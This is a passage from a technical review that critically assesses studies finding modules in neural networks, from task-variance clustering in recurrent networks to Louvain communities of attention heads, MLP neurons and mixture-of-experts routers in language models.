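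In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) refined the measure by dividing 15 tasks into periods, such as seeing a stimulus, remembering it and responding. They found that clusters of units served similar periods in different tasks. For example, disabling one cluster impaired only the tasks that required a delayed response. Another cluster was most active when the network had to respond in the direction opposite the stimulus, and disabling it hardly changed the network's activity in tasks that required a response in the same direction.

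They also trained three networks under each of 48 combinations of settings and compared them with untrained networks, measuring which task periods engaged similar units. Trained networks with quite different settings resembled one another in this respect more than they resembled untrained networks. This is better evidence for a learned organisation than a high Q in one trained network, because the untrained networks received the same inputs.

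The same study shows that any method that sorts individual units can miss divisions in how a network computes. In the 2019 project, networks using the tanh function, which lets activity range from −1 to 1, usually had only two clusters, the minimum the algorithm allowed. Driscoll and colleagues found that tanh networks still separate their tasks by using different patterns of activity across many of the same units. Networks tended to use different units for separate computations when units could output only positive values and training discouraged high activity.

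The number of clusters is also partly arbitrary here. Driscoll and colleagues used the number that best separated the clusters relative to their internal spread, but they regarded this cut-off as arbitrary, so they sometimes combined closely related clusters before disabling them. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* applies task variance to networks trained on five choice tasks, analysing excitatory and inhibitory units separately. The best number of clusters varied slightly between networks, but all had a cluster active in every task and others that specialised in one or two.

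### Are more modular image networks more accurate?

Mostafa and Mondal asked whether modularity rises as a network learns. They trained networks on four image datasets, saved each network at 20 points during training, and built a graph for each layer from the 50 most active neurons per class. They linked two neurons according to how often both exceeded their usual activity. They then correlated the modularity of these graphs with accuracy on the training images.

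The results depended on the layer and on the version of modularity. With a version that lets a neuron belong to several groups, the correlation reached 0.91 in the fourth layer of a network that classified plant leaves, but was 0.14 in its first layer. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of objects, the correlation was 0.87 in the second layer and −0.37 in the sixth. With ordinary modularity, where each neuron belongs to one group, the correlations for these two networks ranged from −0.49 to 0.62.

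Mostafa and Mondal also trained networks on two sets of images with scrambled labels, which kept the networks from learning much. The correlations were mixed there too, from −0.70 to 0.43 with the version that allows overlap. With correct labels, the corresponding correlations were all positive, between 0.53 and 0.78, so this control weakly supports a link with learning.

But accuracy rises over most of training, as do many other properties of a network. Any two quantities that rise together will correlate over 20 successive points, even if neither affects the other. Showing that modularity predicts accuracy would require comparing many separately trained networks, ideally with the same amount of training.

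Lan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Inner Information Analysis Algorithm for Deep Neural Network Based on Community*, tested what groups of neurons do by switching them off. Their method, InnerSightNet, uses a statistical fitting procedure instead of Louvain to group the neurons in a layer by their patterns of positive and negative connections to neighbouring layers. It chooses the number of groups with a score the paper calls Q, which also includes how similarly the neurons in a group respond to inputs, so its values aren't comparable with ordinary modularity.

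In a network that classifies handwritten digits, switching off one group in the first layer reduced accuracy on the digit 3 by 33 percentage points, and on 1 and 2 by 5 to 6 points each. Such selective damage is useful evidence of what a group does, though random groups of the same size would also need to be tested.

A second network, trained to tell cats from dogs, was 98.7% accurate when intact. Switching off one small group in its second layer reduced accuracy to 94.2%, and switching off another reduced it to 98.1%, but switching off both reduced it to 69.9%. Each group could largely make up for the loss of the other, so testing them only separately would have underestimated the importance of both.

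Lan and colleagues also report that switching off a group in the third layer improved accuracy from 98.7% to 98.8%, and conclude that the group had learned noise. The test set contained 1,000 images, so the improvement is one more correct answer, which is no evidence that the group does harm. The group can't matter much to the task, though, since accuracy didn't fall when more than half of that layer's units were switched off.

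## Do groups found in activity match groups found in the weights?

Tanner and colleagues tested partitions from the input weights and the Jacobian, and showed that wiring and activity are related, but not how closely their modules match. A more direct method is to find one partition from the weights and another from the activity, then calculate the adjusted Rand index (ARI) between them. Soligo and colleagues did this for small networks they had trained to have modules. The partitions matched poorly when training put little pressure on the weights to be modular, and more closely when the pressure was strong.

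### A penalty on long connections

The networks were policies, which choose an agent's next move from a description of its surroundings. In one of the three tasks, the agent had to reach a goal on a 4-by-4 grid while avoiding three moving obstacles. Another was the same task on a small three-dimensional grid, and in the last the agent had to reach the correct one of two keys. Each network received the positions of objects relative to the agent and had two hidden layers of 32 units and one output unit for each direction of movement. The agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching its target and 0 otherwise, so its average reward equalled its success rate.

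To encourage modules, Soligo and colleagues gave every unit a position in its layer and added a penalty to the training objective:

penalty = λ Σ log[ (d_ij − 0.95) × |w_ij| + 1 ]

Here w_ij is the weight between units i and j, d_ij is the distance between them, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Neighbouring layers are 1 apart and each layer is 1 wide, so distances range from 1 to 1.41. A small weight that crosses the full width of the network therefore adds about nine times as much to the penalty as an equal weight that runs straight ahead. Because of the logarithm, two equal weights add more to the penalty than one weight twice as large, which favours a few strong connections over many weak ones.

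Training could still get stuck with a long, important connection. To prevent this, the procedure regularly took the ten units in each layer with the largest total weight and tested swapping each one with every other unit in the layer. It kept the swap that reduced the penalty most. Units keep their weights when they move, so a swap doesn't change what the network computes.

As the penalty grew, the units that handled one axis of movement separated from the rest. For example, inputs for horizontal positions ended up connected mainly to the outputs for moving left and right. Under a strong penalty, the modules in the obstacle tasks became fully independent, but those in the key task still shared the input that identified the correct key, because both needed it. At the strength where modules first appeared, success rates were 11.4% and 12.5% lower in the obstacle tasks but only 0.8% lower in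 the key task. The networks also had 3.5% to 11% as many weights as ordinary ones.

### Why plain Louvain cuts layered modules

These modules are easy to see in a drawing of the network, but Louvain often failed to find them in the weights. The usual baseline, k_i k_j / 2m, allows a link between any two units, but in a layered network only units in neighbouring layers can be linked. A module that runs from input to output therefore contains many pairs with no link, such as two units in the same layer, and each of these pairs lowers Q.

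Suppose a network consists of two equal modules with no links between them. Each module has three layers of weights, with 20% of its weight in the middle layer and 40% in each outer layer. Treating each module as one group gives a Q of 0.5. Splitting each module in two at the middle layer reduces the share of weight inside groups from 1 to 0.8, but it also reduces the baseline share from 0.5 to 0.25, so Q rises to 0.55. Louvain would then tend to return four groups, even though the network has two separate parts. With equal outer layers, the split raises Q whenever the middle layer holds less than a quarter of each module's weight.

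Input units cause a different problem because each one may feed many units in the first hidden layer. These dense connections can score well as a group even though they cover only one layer of weights. Soligo and colleagues therefore left the input units out when they ran Louvain, then added each one to the group it was most strongly connected to. They did this for both the weights and the correlations.

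### Merging groups to improve the match

To repair the cuts, Soligo and colleagues repeatedly merged neighbouring groups in the weight partition. Each time, they chose the merger that most increased the sum of two scores, and they stopped when no merger increased it. One score was the ARI between the weight partition and the activity partition. The other was isolation, which for a single group is

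isolation = W_int / (W_int + W_ext)

where W_int is the total absolute weight inside the group and W_ext is the total absolute weight of its connections to other groups. The isolation of a partition is the average over its groups. These are the average results over eight penalty strengths and the three tasks, with ten networks for each combination:

| Method applied to the weights | Isolation | ARI with the activity partition |
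|---|---|---|
| Plain Louvain | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| Louvain with input units added afterwards | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Plain Louvain, then merging | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Input units added afterwards, then merging | 0.92 | 0.63 |

The paper's reported gains of 16.8% in isolation and 33.7% in alignment came from merging after plain Louvain. Both figures are absolute differences between scores. In relative terms, the ARI more than doubled.

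The merging step used these two scores to select partitions, so neither gain is independent evidence that structural and functional modules match. Isolation also tends to rise as the number of groups falls, because it has no baseline. If all the weights in a network are equal, dividing every layer evenly among four groups gives an isolation of 0.14, while dividing it between two gives 0.33.

The ARI before merging is more informative, because Louvain found the unmerged weight partition without using the activity. When input units were added afterwards, this ARI rose from 0.14 at the weakest penalty to 0.49 at the strongest. This is good evidence that the penalty made the groups in the weights and the activity match more closely. The ARI may understate the match, because it falls when a partition splits whole modules.

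A fair test of the higher scores would be to shuffle the labels of the activity partition among the units, repeat the merging against the shuffled labels, and record the resulting ARI. Holding back some of the recording would probably not be enough, because Soligo and colleagues recorded 10,000 episodes and two halves should give nearly the same activity partition.

Modules that are isolated in the weights don't always match the groups found in activity. When Soligo and colleagues changed the penalty so that it exempted straight connections, isolation was high but the ARI never exceeded 0.3.

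Negative correlations could also affect the match. A unit that promotes moving left and one that promotes moving right belong to the same module in the weights, but their activity may well be negatively correlated. Soligo and colleagues describe the correlations themselves as the links, which would tend to put such units in different modules.

The paper's formula for the ARI contains a mistake. In the earlier notation for counting pairs, the two versions are:

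printed: (2P₁₂ − P₁P₂) / (P₁ + P₂ − 2P₁₂)

standard: (2P₁₂ − 2P₁P₂/P_all) / (P₁ + P₂ − 2P₁P₂/P_all)

The printed formula does not divide by the number of pairs, and its denominator subtracts the actual agreement instead of the expected agreement. It gives −6.8 instead of 0.32 for the earlier example in which one of six units moves, and it divides by zero when the two partitions are identical. The scores in the paper all lie between 0 and 1, so the software presumably used the standard formula.

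### Disabling one module

To test what the modules do, Soligo and colleagues tried to disable one module at a time by setting all its parameters to −50. In a network for the three-dimensional task, this reduced the share of moves that went forward or backward by 83%. In a key-task network trained with a strong penalty, disabling one module reduced the share of vertical moves by 95%. The effect was weaker for some of the seven modules they tested. In a key-task network trained with a weak penalty, disabling the horizontal module reduced horizontal moves only from 50% to 28% of the total.

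Part of this effect may arise because a module that runs through the whole network includes the output units for its own axis, so large negative parameters can suppress those moves directly, whatever the rest of the module does. Reversing the sign of every parameter in a module is a better test, because the module stays active but should now favour the wrong moves. When Soligo and colleagues did this to the vertical module of the strongly penalised key network, the success rate fell from 94% to 14%, and 99% of the agent's moves were vertical.

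They also argue that the remaining modules could still make decisions after one was disabled, because the share of moves that ended in failure did not rise in the obstacle tasks. But the damaged agents made many more moves. In the three-dimensional network, the paper's figures imply that disabling the forward-backward module lengthened the average episode from under 3 moves to about 25. A smaller share of moves ended in failure, but the success rate fell from 77% to 40%.

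All of these interventions targeted modules from the weight partition. Where the two partitions disagree, disabling the activity modules as well would help show which partition better describes the network's working parts.

### Activity can separate while the weights barely do

Soligo and colleagues penalised the weights during training. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization*, the published version of the preprint by Tomoda and colleagues, instead penalised the information shared between the activity of two fixed groups of 20 units in the memory task described earlier. A second network estimated this shared information.

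The fixed division had an average Q of 0.30 in the correlation matrix but only 0.11 in the recurrent weights. In another task, where a network had to separate the sum of two chaotic signals into its parts, the values were 0.38 and 0.09. Q values for correlations and weights are only roughly comparable, because Q also depends on how evenly links are spread.

Tomoda and colleagues also searched the correlation matrix for communities without using the fixed groups. In the signal task, the search recovered the groups almost perfectly, with a normalised mutual information of 0.93, compared with 0.02 in networks trained without the penalty. The groups were therefore functional modules, at least in the sense that a search could find them.

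The weight Q stayed below 0.1 in 10 of the 20 networks trained on the memory task. Tomoda and colleagues examined one of these networks and found that one group performed almost all of the task, while the other group's activity was mostly noise. The two groups therefore shared little information, which satisfied the penalty without dividing the task between them.

In the ten networks that developed structural modules, the activity Q rose quickly during the first 300 of 1,000 training steps, while the weight Q rose more gradually. The activity Q also rose first in the signal task. Tomoda and colleagues conclude that functional specialisation precedes and probably drives structural reorganisation.

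The order alone is weak evidence for that. Apart from noise, a network's activity on given inputs depends entirely on its weights, so the correlations could have changed only after some weights did. A more modest interpretation is that small weight changes can separate the activity of two groups, while visible blocks in the weight matrix require larger ones. The penalty also acted directly on the activity, so it is unsurprising that the activity Q rose first.

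Whether the weights also became modular depended partly on a second penalty, on the squares of the weights. When Tomoda and colleagues removed this penalty in the signal task, the weight Q fell from 0.09 to 0.01 but the activity Q stayed at 0.38. Activity can therefore have clear modules when the recurrent weights show almost none. However, the weight Q covered only one of the network's three recurrent weight matrices, so the other two may have contained some modular structure.

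### Other ways to make wiring follow function

In *Brain-inspired wiring economics for artificial neural networks*, Zhang, Moore and colleagues (2025) placed 131 recurrent units at random points on a circle and penalised every connection in proportion to its length and strength. Training also replaced some connections with new ones, favouring short connections. As the wiring penalty increased, modularity rose and peaked near the range where accuracy was best, and both fell beyond that range.

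Zhang and colleagues used Louvain to partition the wiring of networks that recognise human activities, such as walking or lying down. A network trained with the penalty had four distinct modules, while one trained without it had more modules, but they were indistinct. They then removed one module at a time and measured the change in accuracy for each of seven categories. The drop in accuracy varied more across categories and modules in the network trained with the penalty.

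This suggests that the modules were specialised, but their size could explain part of the difference. If the same 131 units are divided into more modules, each module is smaller on average, and removing fewer units usually harms all of the network's abilities less. Removing random groups of the same sizes would control for this. In the example network, removing any one of three modules almost eliminated the network's ability to recognise walking, so all three must have contributed to it.

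*Growing Brains* compares functional groups with the positions of units, not with a partition of the weights. Liu and colleagues arranged 400 recurrent units on a grid, trained them on 20 cognitive tasks, and grouped them by task variance. When training penalised long connections and allowed units to swap places, members of the same group were significantly closer together than in 10,000 random rearrangements. Without a penalty, or with one that ignored distance, they were no closer than in the rearrangements.

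We can infer little about the wiring of these control networks from this result. Without a penalty on distance, a unit's position has no effect on training, so training can't make a functional group local even if its members are densely connected to one another. Partitioning the weights of the control networks would show whether they have structural modules that match the functional groups.

In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) explain why ordinary training rarely produces modular weights, even when a task has separate parts. Their task had four inputs and four outputs, and each output depended on just one input. A network can solve it modularly by giving each input its own channel, or it can mix the inputs in its early layers and undo the mixing later. There are vastly more solutions of the second kind.

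Qian and colleagues added random noise to the activity of each unit during training. Noise of a constant size left the weights mixed, but noise that grew with a unit's activity separated them into four channels. In a network with one hidden layer, constant noise has the same effect as a penalty on squared weights, which does not favour unmixed solutions over mixed ones. Noise proportional to activity acts roughly like a different penalty:

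Σ w_ij² × h_j²

where h_j is the activity of unit j and w_ij is the weight from it to unit i in the next layer. Training with this penalty and no noise also produced modular weights, provided that the units responded nonlinearly to their inputs. The number of training examples required grew exponentially with the number of separate inputs, which could make the method impractical for tasks with many parts.

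The two studies' results are consistent. In Tomoda and colleagues' signal task, penalising squared weights helped to produce structural modules only when combined with the penalty on shared information. Without the shared-information penalty, the modularity Q of the weights was about zero.

### Why modular weights need not give specialised function

The networks that Béna and Goodman built from two halves help to explain why separate wiring doesn't guarantee separate functions. Their Q depends only on p, the share of possible connections between the halves that exist:

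Q = (1 − p) / 2(1 + p)

Each half had 25 units, so there were 625 possible connections in each direction.

| Connections in each direction | p | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 625 | 1 | 0 |
| 69 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.498 |

The halves needed to send each other only one bit, but at a Q of 0.40 they had 69 connections in each direction, enough to send far more. Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways, including training a separate network to identify each digit from the activity of each half. All three measures stayed low even at Q values above 0.4 and rose sharply only near the maximum of 0.5. Specialisation depends on how much information the connections between groups can carry, while Q reflects only their share of all connections.

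How much the halves specialised depended on their inputs and size, as well as on the wiring between them. They specialised less when the two digits were often the same, because recognising one then helped to predict the other. They also specialised less when both halves received both digits, unless each half was too small to recognise both.

Specialisation could also change within a trial. With many connections, it dropped as soon as the halves began to communicate. If the input was noisy, it kept falling as they exchanged more information. The weights stayed the same throughout, so how well structural and functional modules match may depend on which time steps go into the correlation matrix.

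In *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases*, Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues (2026) nevertheless infer function from wiring. They built several types of recurrent network using data from the mouse visual cortex, and they interpret Q values of 0.4 to 0.5 in the weights as a sign of distinct functional subnetworks. But one of these highly modular types performed poorly on two of the three tasks, while a less modular type was among the most accurate.

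### When the two kinds of module agree

Inputs can create or hide functional modules even when the wiring is completely modular. Suppose two groups have no connections between them, every unit correlates at 0.9 with its own group's input, and the rest of each unit's activity is independent. Two units then correlate at 0.81 if they are in the same group and at 0.81r if they are in different groups, where r is the correlation between the two inputs.

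If the two groups' inputs are independent, the correlation matrix has the same two blocks as the weights. If the inputs correlate at 0.9, the correlations are 0.81 within groups and 0.73 between them, so errors in a short recording could hide the boundary between the groups. If both groups receive the same input, every pair correlates at 0.81 and the activity has no modules.

Conversely, functional modules can be separate even if many connections run between them. A unit may receive signals from the other group through both positive and negative weights, and if these signals largely cancel out, its activity is almost unaffected. Researchers usually take the absolute values of weights before looking for structural modules, so all these connections count as links between the groups. This cancellation could help explain why Tomoda and colleagues found such different values of Q in activity and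 weights.

Groups found in the weights are most likely to match groups found in activity when different parts of a task depend on nearly independent inputs and training removes connections the network doesn't need. Soligo and colleagues' obstacle tasks nearly meet both conditions, because the agent can mostly handle each axis separately and a training penalty removes most of the connections it doesn't need. Ordinary training lacks such a penalty, and the parts of a network often share inputs, so a partition of the weights is a poor substitute for a partition of the activity.

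## What has the method found in transformers?

Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer in turn reads the stream and adds its output to it. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, while the MLP layers between them, made of ordinary neurons, work on one token at a time. Because the heads share the stream, it can inflate correlations between them.

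Li and colleagues applied most of the procedure to attention heads, though they did not disable any. They correlated the norms (lengths) of the heads' outputs after removing the effect of the residual stream's norm. Their formula labels the stream with a zero, which usually denotes its state before the first layer. If they used that state, the correction does not account for what the layers add to the stream, which could help explain why heads in the same layer still correlated strongly.

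They then set negative correlations to zero and ran Louvain at 16 values of γ from 0.5 to 2, with one random seed. They report keeping the partition with the highest Q(γ), so that known labels could not influence the choice. The aim is sensible, but the rule can't have worked as written. Q(γ) falls as γ rises, and at γ = 0.5 a single group containing every head scores 0.5, yet the Q they report for GPT-2 Small is only 0.176. The code may have scored every partition with ordinary Q, which amounts to choosing γ = 1. The paper doesn't give the chosen γ or show whether neighbouring values lead to similar communities.

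### Heads that share weights

Llama-3.1-8B is a useful test of the method because its attention heads have a known grouping. Each layer has 32 heads in eight sets of four, and the heads in a set share some of the weights that determine what they can look up and copy from other tokens. Before collecting data, Li and colleagues predicted that activity would be more strongly related between heads in the same set, and that these heads would tend to fall in the same community.

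Both predictions held in a recording of about 50,000 tokens. Correlations between heads in the same set averaged 0.36 in size, compared with 0.18 for heads in the same layer but different sets. On average, 79.5% of a set's heads were in the same community. When Li and colleagues shuffled heads within each layer, the average fell to 68.5%, and none of the 10,000 shuffles matched the real value, so the communities don't simply follow the layers.

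The effect on communities is clear but modest, with about 3.2 of the four heads staying together instead of 2.7. Engineers built the sharing of weights into the model, so an untrained Llama has it too and might show the same pattern, but Li and colleagues ran an untrained control only for GPT-2 Small. The result therefore shows that the method can detect a known structure, but not that training produced it.

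### A known circuit in GPT-2 Small

The test on GPT-2 Small used a structure that the model had learned in training. Wang and colleagues had earlier found that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads help it complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went home, and Tom gave the keys to" with "Anna". They sorted these heads into seven roles by intervening on them. For example, some heads detect the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the output.

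Li and colleagues found communities in activity on 100,000 tokens of general text and compared them with these roles. They define purity as the share of the 26 heads that belong to the main community for their role. This reverses the usual definition, so putting every head in one community gives a perfect score. Normalised mutual information (NMI) is a useful check because it would be zero in that case.

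The last row of the table is a comparison that the paper doesn't make. It divides the model's 12 layers into three blocks of four and treats each block as a community, using the positions of the heads in the published circuit.

| Grouping of the 26 heads | NMI | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| Communities from plain correlations | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Communities after removing the stream's length | 0.37 | 0.81 |
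| The same communities with roles shuffled (average) | 0.17 | 0.66 |
| Communities in an untrained copy | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Three blocks of four layers | 0.57 | 0.88 |

The communities match the roles better than chance. The four p-values range from 0.0003 to 0.006, all below the corrected threshold of 0.0125. The shuffled average of 0.17 is a better reference point for the NMI than the untrained copy's 0.05, because it comes from the same communities. Correcting for it lowers the two NMI values to 0.29 and 0.24.

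But the blocks of layers match the roles better than the communities do, even though they use no activity data. The NMI between the blocks and the roles is still about 0.46 after correcting for chance. Heads with the same role tend to be at similar depths. The ones that detect repeated names are in the first four layers, and the 13 that directly promote or suppress names in the output are in the last three. Communities that roughly followed depth would therefore pass Li and colleagues' test, which shuffles roles among all 26 heads regardless of layer. The untrained copy doesn't rule this out, because early and late heads may behave differently only after training.

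Shuffling roles only among heads at similar depths would be a stricter test. The 13 late heads would be a good place to start because they have three different roles. Until someone does this, the result is weak evidence that correlated activity can identify what heads do.

### Does Q beat a null?

Agreement with labels does not show whether the correlation matrix has more modular structure than chance would produce. Li and colleagues have two nulls that bear on this, rewired links and phase-randomised signals, but they report no result for Q from either.

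Their appendix does compare Q in the trained model (0.176) with Q in a single untrained copy (0.008), and they take the roughly 21-fold difference as confirmation that the structure comes from the learned weights. However, 144 unrelated heads would have a Q of about 0.11 after negative correlations were set to zero. A value as low as 0.008 suggests that nearly all heads in the untrained copy rise and fall together, which leaves Louvain with little to divide.

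Training has clearly changed the correlations, but the ratio of 21 exaggerates how modular they have become. The trained model's Q is higher than pure noise would give, though surrogates that keep a shared signal would be a stricter test.

### Weights and activity across depth

Li and colleagues also tested whether heads with strong connections in the weights have correlated activity. One head can affect a later one through the later head's queries or keys, which together determine the tokens it attends to, or through its values, which determine what it copies from them. They added up the strengths of these three routes for every pair of heads in different layers, then tested whether pairs with higher totals also had more strongly correlated activity.

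| Model | All pairs | Early third | Middle third | Late third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| GPT-2 Small | −0.03 | not given | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.00 | 0.40 | not given | −0.07 |

These relationships are mostly weak. Even the highest value, 0.40, means the weights account for only 16% of the variation in activity correlations. Some mismatch is expected because the structural measure describes what the weights make possible rather than what the model does on a particular text. The paper gives no null distribution for these values, so the smaller ones are hard to distinguish from chance.

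GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M have the same number of layers and heads, and Li and colleagues attribute the differences between them to training. But the models also differ in design, because they encode token positions differently, and they number their tokens differently. Li and colleagues stored the text as GPT-2 token numbers and say both models received the identical corpus. If Pythia received those numbers without conversion, it was processing nonsense. Li and colleagues also compared only one model of each kind, so we can't tell how much the pattern would vary between training runs of the same model.

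The analysis leaves out MLP layers and relies on correlations. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that they have validated the method on known structures but have not yet used it to discover new circuits.

### Nine sentences about cars, houses and cats

In a supplementary experiment, Tanner and colleagues tested whether modules in GPT-2 depend on the meaning of its input. They used nine sentences, combining three subjects (cars, houses and cats) with three forms ("What is a", "Where is the" and "This is a"). They found a partition for each sentence in each of the first three layers, then compared the partitions.

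In the first layer, partitions were more similar when two sentences shared a subject or a form. Tanner and colleagues conclude that only the subject mattered in the next two layers, but their p-values for form in those layers are 0.02 and 0.001. The effect of form seems to have weakened without disappearing. They don't name the similarity measure, but it was probably the adjusted Rand index, which they used in what they call a similar experiment on handwritten digits.

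The p-values for subject are all below 10⁻¹⁵, but nine sentences are too few to justify p-values that small. There are only 280 ways to sort nine sentences into three groups of three, so a permutation test could not give a p-value below about 0.004.

It is also doubtful that the partitions reflect meaning. All three sentences about cars use the same word for a car, and activity in early layers still closely reflects the words themselves. Each sentence has only about five tokens, so if Tanner and colleagues correlated activity over tokens, one shared word could strongly affect the whole correlation matrix, and unrelated units would typically correlate at around ±0.45 by chance. Using "automobile" in one sentence and "car" in another would help separate meaning from wording.

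### Neurons for rare words

Liu found no modules among the neurons that matter for predicting rare tokens. Liu disabled neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 XL and Pythia models one at a time and measured how much the prediction error changed. For common tokens, the effect shrank steadily from the most influential neuron to the least. For rare tokens, the 15 to 20 most influential neurons had a larger effect than this trend would give. Liu calls these plateau neurons.

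Liu divided these neurons into excitatory and inhibitory groups and correlated their activity over 1,000 contexts. Liu then ran Louvain 100 times on each group and kept the highest signed modularity. The table compares the results with those for the 100 random sets.

| Model | Excitatory plateau neurons | Inhibitory plateau neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
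| GPT-2 XL | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

None of the differences from random sets was significant, with p-values between 0.42 and 0.84. Spectral clustering gave the same result. Liu concludes that the specialised neurons are distributed across the layer instead of forming modules.

The test can't support that conclusion, because it only detects divisions within the set of plateau neurons. If all of them rose and fell together, they would form a single module of rare-word neurons, but Q would be zero because the best partition would put the whole set in one group. Liu could have compared the average correlation among plateau neurons with that in random sets, or partitioned the whole layer and checked whether the plateau neurons fell in the same module. The sets are also small, so the test could easily miss a real difference.

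Liu's more direct evidence about attention heads suggests that no single head is responsible for activating plateau neurons. Disabling the most important head reduced these neurons' activity by about 8%, compared with 7% for a random head, while disabling every head in a layer reduced it by 42% to 45%.

### Grouping neurons by influence

Shilov and colleagues have the strongest evidence for useful groups of neurons in a language model, which they found without using activity correlations. For each of ten million prompts, they estimated how much every MLP neuron in Llama-3.1-8B influenced the model's top prediction and selected the five most influential in each layer. They linked pairs of neurons that were selected together far more often than expected from how often each was selected. They then ran the Leiden algorithm with the constant Potts model at six values of γ and pooled the communities.

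They tested the communities on about ten million other prompts. On 10.3% of the prompts, at least one community of up to 128 neurons was both necessary and sufficient for what one or more layers contributed to the prediction. The best single value of the resolution parameter γ covered 5.7% of the prompts, so using that value alone would have missed almost half of the 10.3%.

In a smaller comparison, with one million prompts, Shilov and colleagues found that communities based on neurons' influence on the prediction covered 9.9% of prompts. When they instead selected the most active neurons, regardless of influence, coverage fell to between 2.5% and 2.7%. Shuffling neurons among the influence-based communities gave slightly higher coverage, 2.9%, though the shuffled groups still had the advantage of containing influential neurons. The activity scores are not correlations, but the result suggests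 that neurons which are active together may have little joint effect on the prediction, which is a concern for methods based on activity.

Most of the communities have narrow functions. An automated classification assigned 42% of them to common phrases such as "each other" and only 3% to grammar, although the grammar communities covered 15% of the explained prompts. One eight-neuron community helps with addition. Another helps the model copy a name from earlier in the text. Removing one of its neurons almost eliminates the effect, which is not the case for the six-neuron community for "an".

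Shilov and colleagues caution that the communities depend on the data and the resolution. Each partition also assigns each neuron to a single community, even if the neuron has several functions, and pooling partitions only partly solves this. The roughly 90% of prompts that remain unexplained might involve computations spread over many neurons, or groups that the method failed to find.

### Communities of experts

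Many recent models are mixtures of experts. In place of a single MLP layer, they have dozens of smaller networks called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. This makes it easy to build a network whose units are experts, where the link between two experts reflects how often the router selects both for the same token.

According to *Shape Mutating Expert Compression* (2026), the experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B form communities that persist across 13 datasets, with code and mathematics producing the most distinctive patterns. The experts' weights are nearly unrelated, so partitioning the experts by weight similarity would probably miss these communities.

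Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested in *Router Prior Bias* whether preserving such communities helps when a model is trained further. They kept the strongest 10% of links in each layer, ran Louvain before and after training, and compared the partitions using NMI. In Moonlight-16B-A3B, gently pulling the router towards its original choices preserved more of the communities than the usual pressure to use all experts equally. It also raised accuracy on mathematics to 45.8%, compared with 31.9% under the usual pressure and 29.4% with neither.

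The communities do not appear to have caused the improvement. When Lee and colleagues forced the router to use the experts that the original router favoured on average for each question or answer, the communities survived at least as well, but performance fell sharply. They therefore describe the communities as a "footprint" of the gentler training, not the source of its benefits. An intervention like this is worth doing even when modularity and performance rise together, because the correlation alone doesn't show that one causes the other.

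Experiments that disable experts also support only cautious conclusions. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, studied Command A+, a model with 218 billion parameters. For each of six areas, they selected the 16 experts that the router most favoured for that kind of text, rather than grouping experts with Louvain. They fixed these families before disabling any experts. A family counted as a module if disabling it did more damage in its own area than disabling 16 random experts did, and at least three times as much damage there as in any other area.

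Only the Arabic family clearly passed. Disabling it made the model about six times as uncertain about each token of Arabic text, with much less effect on other languages. Spanish passed by 0.002, but failed once Salomone and colleagues allowed for sampling error. Mathematics appeared selective when they measured the probability of correct solutions, but not when they measured accuracy, because general reasoning also suffered. The accuracy test used only 25 mathematics problems, so that contrast is uncertain.

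In most of the areas Salomone and colleagues studied, then, the experts that a router prefers matter for that area but also for other things. They draw no conclusion about how common modules are in other models. Their method recovered the separate language and task experts that earlier research had reported in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which suggests it can detect such a separation when one exists.

### Learned features and skills

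Researchers can also group features rather than neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. These features often respond to recognisable kinds of text. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) clusters features from GPT-2 Small by the patterns of words that appear together near their strongest activations. The clusters include features for punctuation, particular languages and scripts, and code-like text.

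Two features can respond to similar kinds of text without ever being active at the same time, so these clusters aren't functional modules. The work is a proof of concept on an artificial mixture of texts, and the paper presents the clusters as an addition to simpler comparisons of words and weights. Applying the usual procedure directly would mean correlating the features' activity over a large body of text. But most features are inactive on most tokens, so many of those correlations would be based on very few examples.

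*Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025) groups skills into communities with Louvain and compares these communities with categories of human cognitive function, using the adjusted Rand index and a chance-corrected version of NMI. Both scores stayed near zero, as they would for a random partition, at every level of pruning (deleting less important parts of the model) and for each pruning method. The communities might still reflect how the models are organised, but labels from human psychology don't describe that organisation.

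### Functional network fingerprints

Groups of neurons can also help show whether one model derives from another. In *FNF*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) found such groups with independent component analysis, which separates a recording into patterns that are as statistically independent as possible. Unlike Louvain, it lets a neuron belong to several groups. They extracted 64 groups, which they call "functional networks", from each model, averaged the activity of each network's most prominent neurons, and correlated the averages between models on the same text. The fingerprint score is the highest correlation between any network in one model and any network in the other.

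| Comparison | Score |
|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B and its chat version | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B (both instruction-tuned) | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (instruction-tuned) and LLaMA3-8B | 0.38 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat and Amber (same design, trained separately) | 0.30 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat and OpenLLaMA-7B (same design, trained separately) | 0.21 |

Amber and OpenLLaMA share LLaMA2's design, so their low scores are better evidence that training shapes activity than the comparison of GPT-2 with Pythia. The method separates closely related models from unrelated ones well, but the gap between 0.46 and 0.38 is narrow. Each score is also the highest of 4,096 correlations, so unrelated models will score above zero by chance, and the paper reports no null distribution to show by how much.

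The fingerprints don't depend on the networks being real divisions of the model. A chat model inherits most of its weights from the original, so almost any fixed set of neurons would probably have similar average activity in both. Repeating the comparison with random sets of neurons would show how much the functional networks contribute.

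## Do trained networks divide into separate groups at all?

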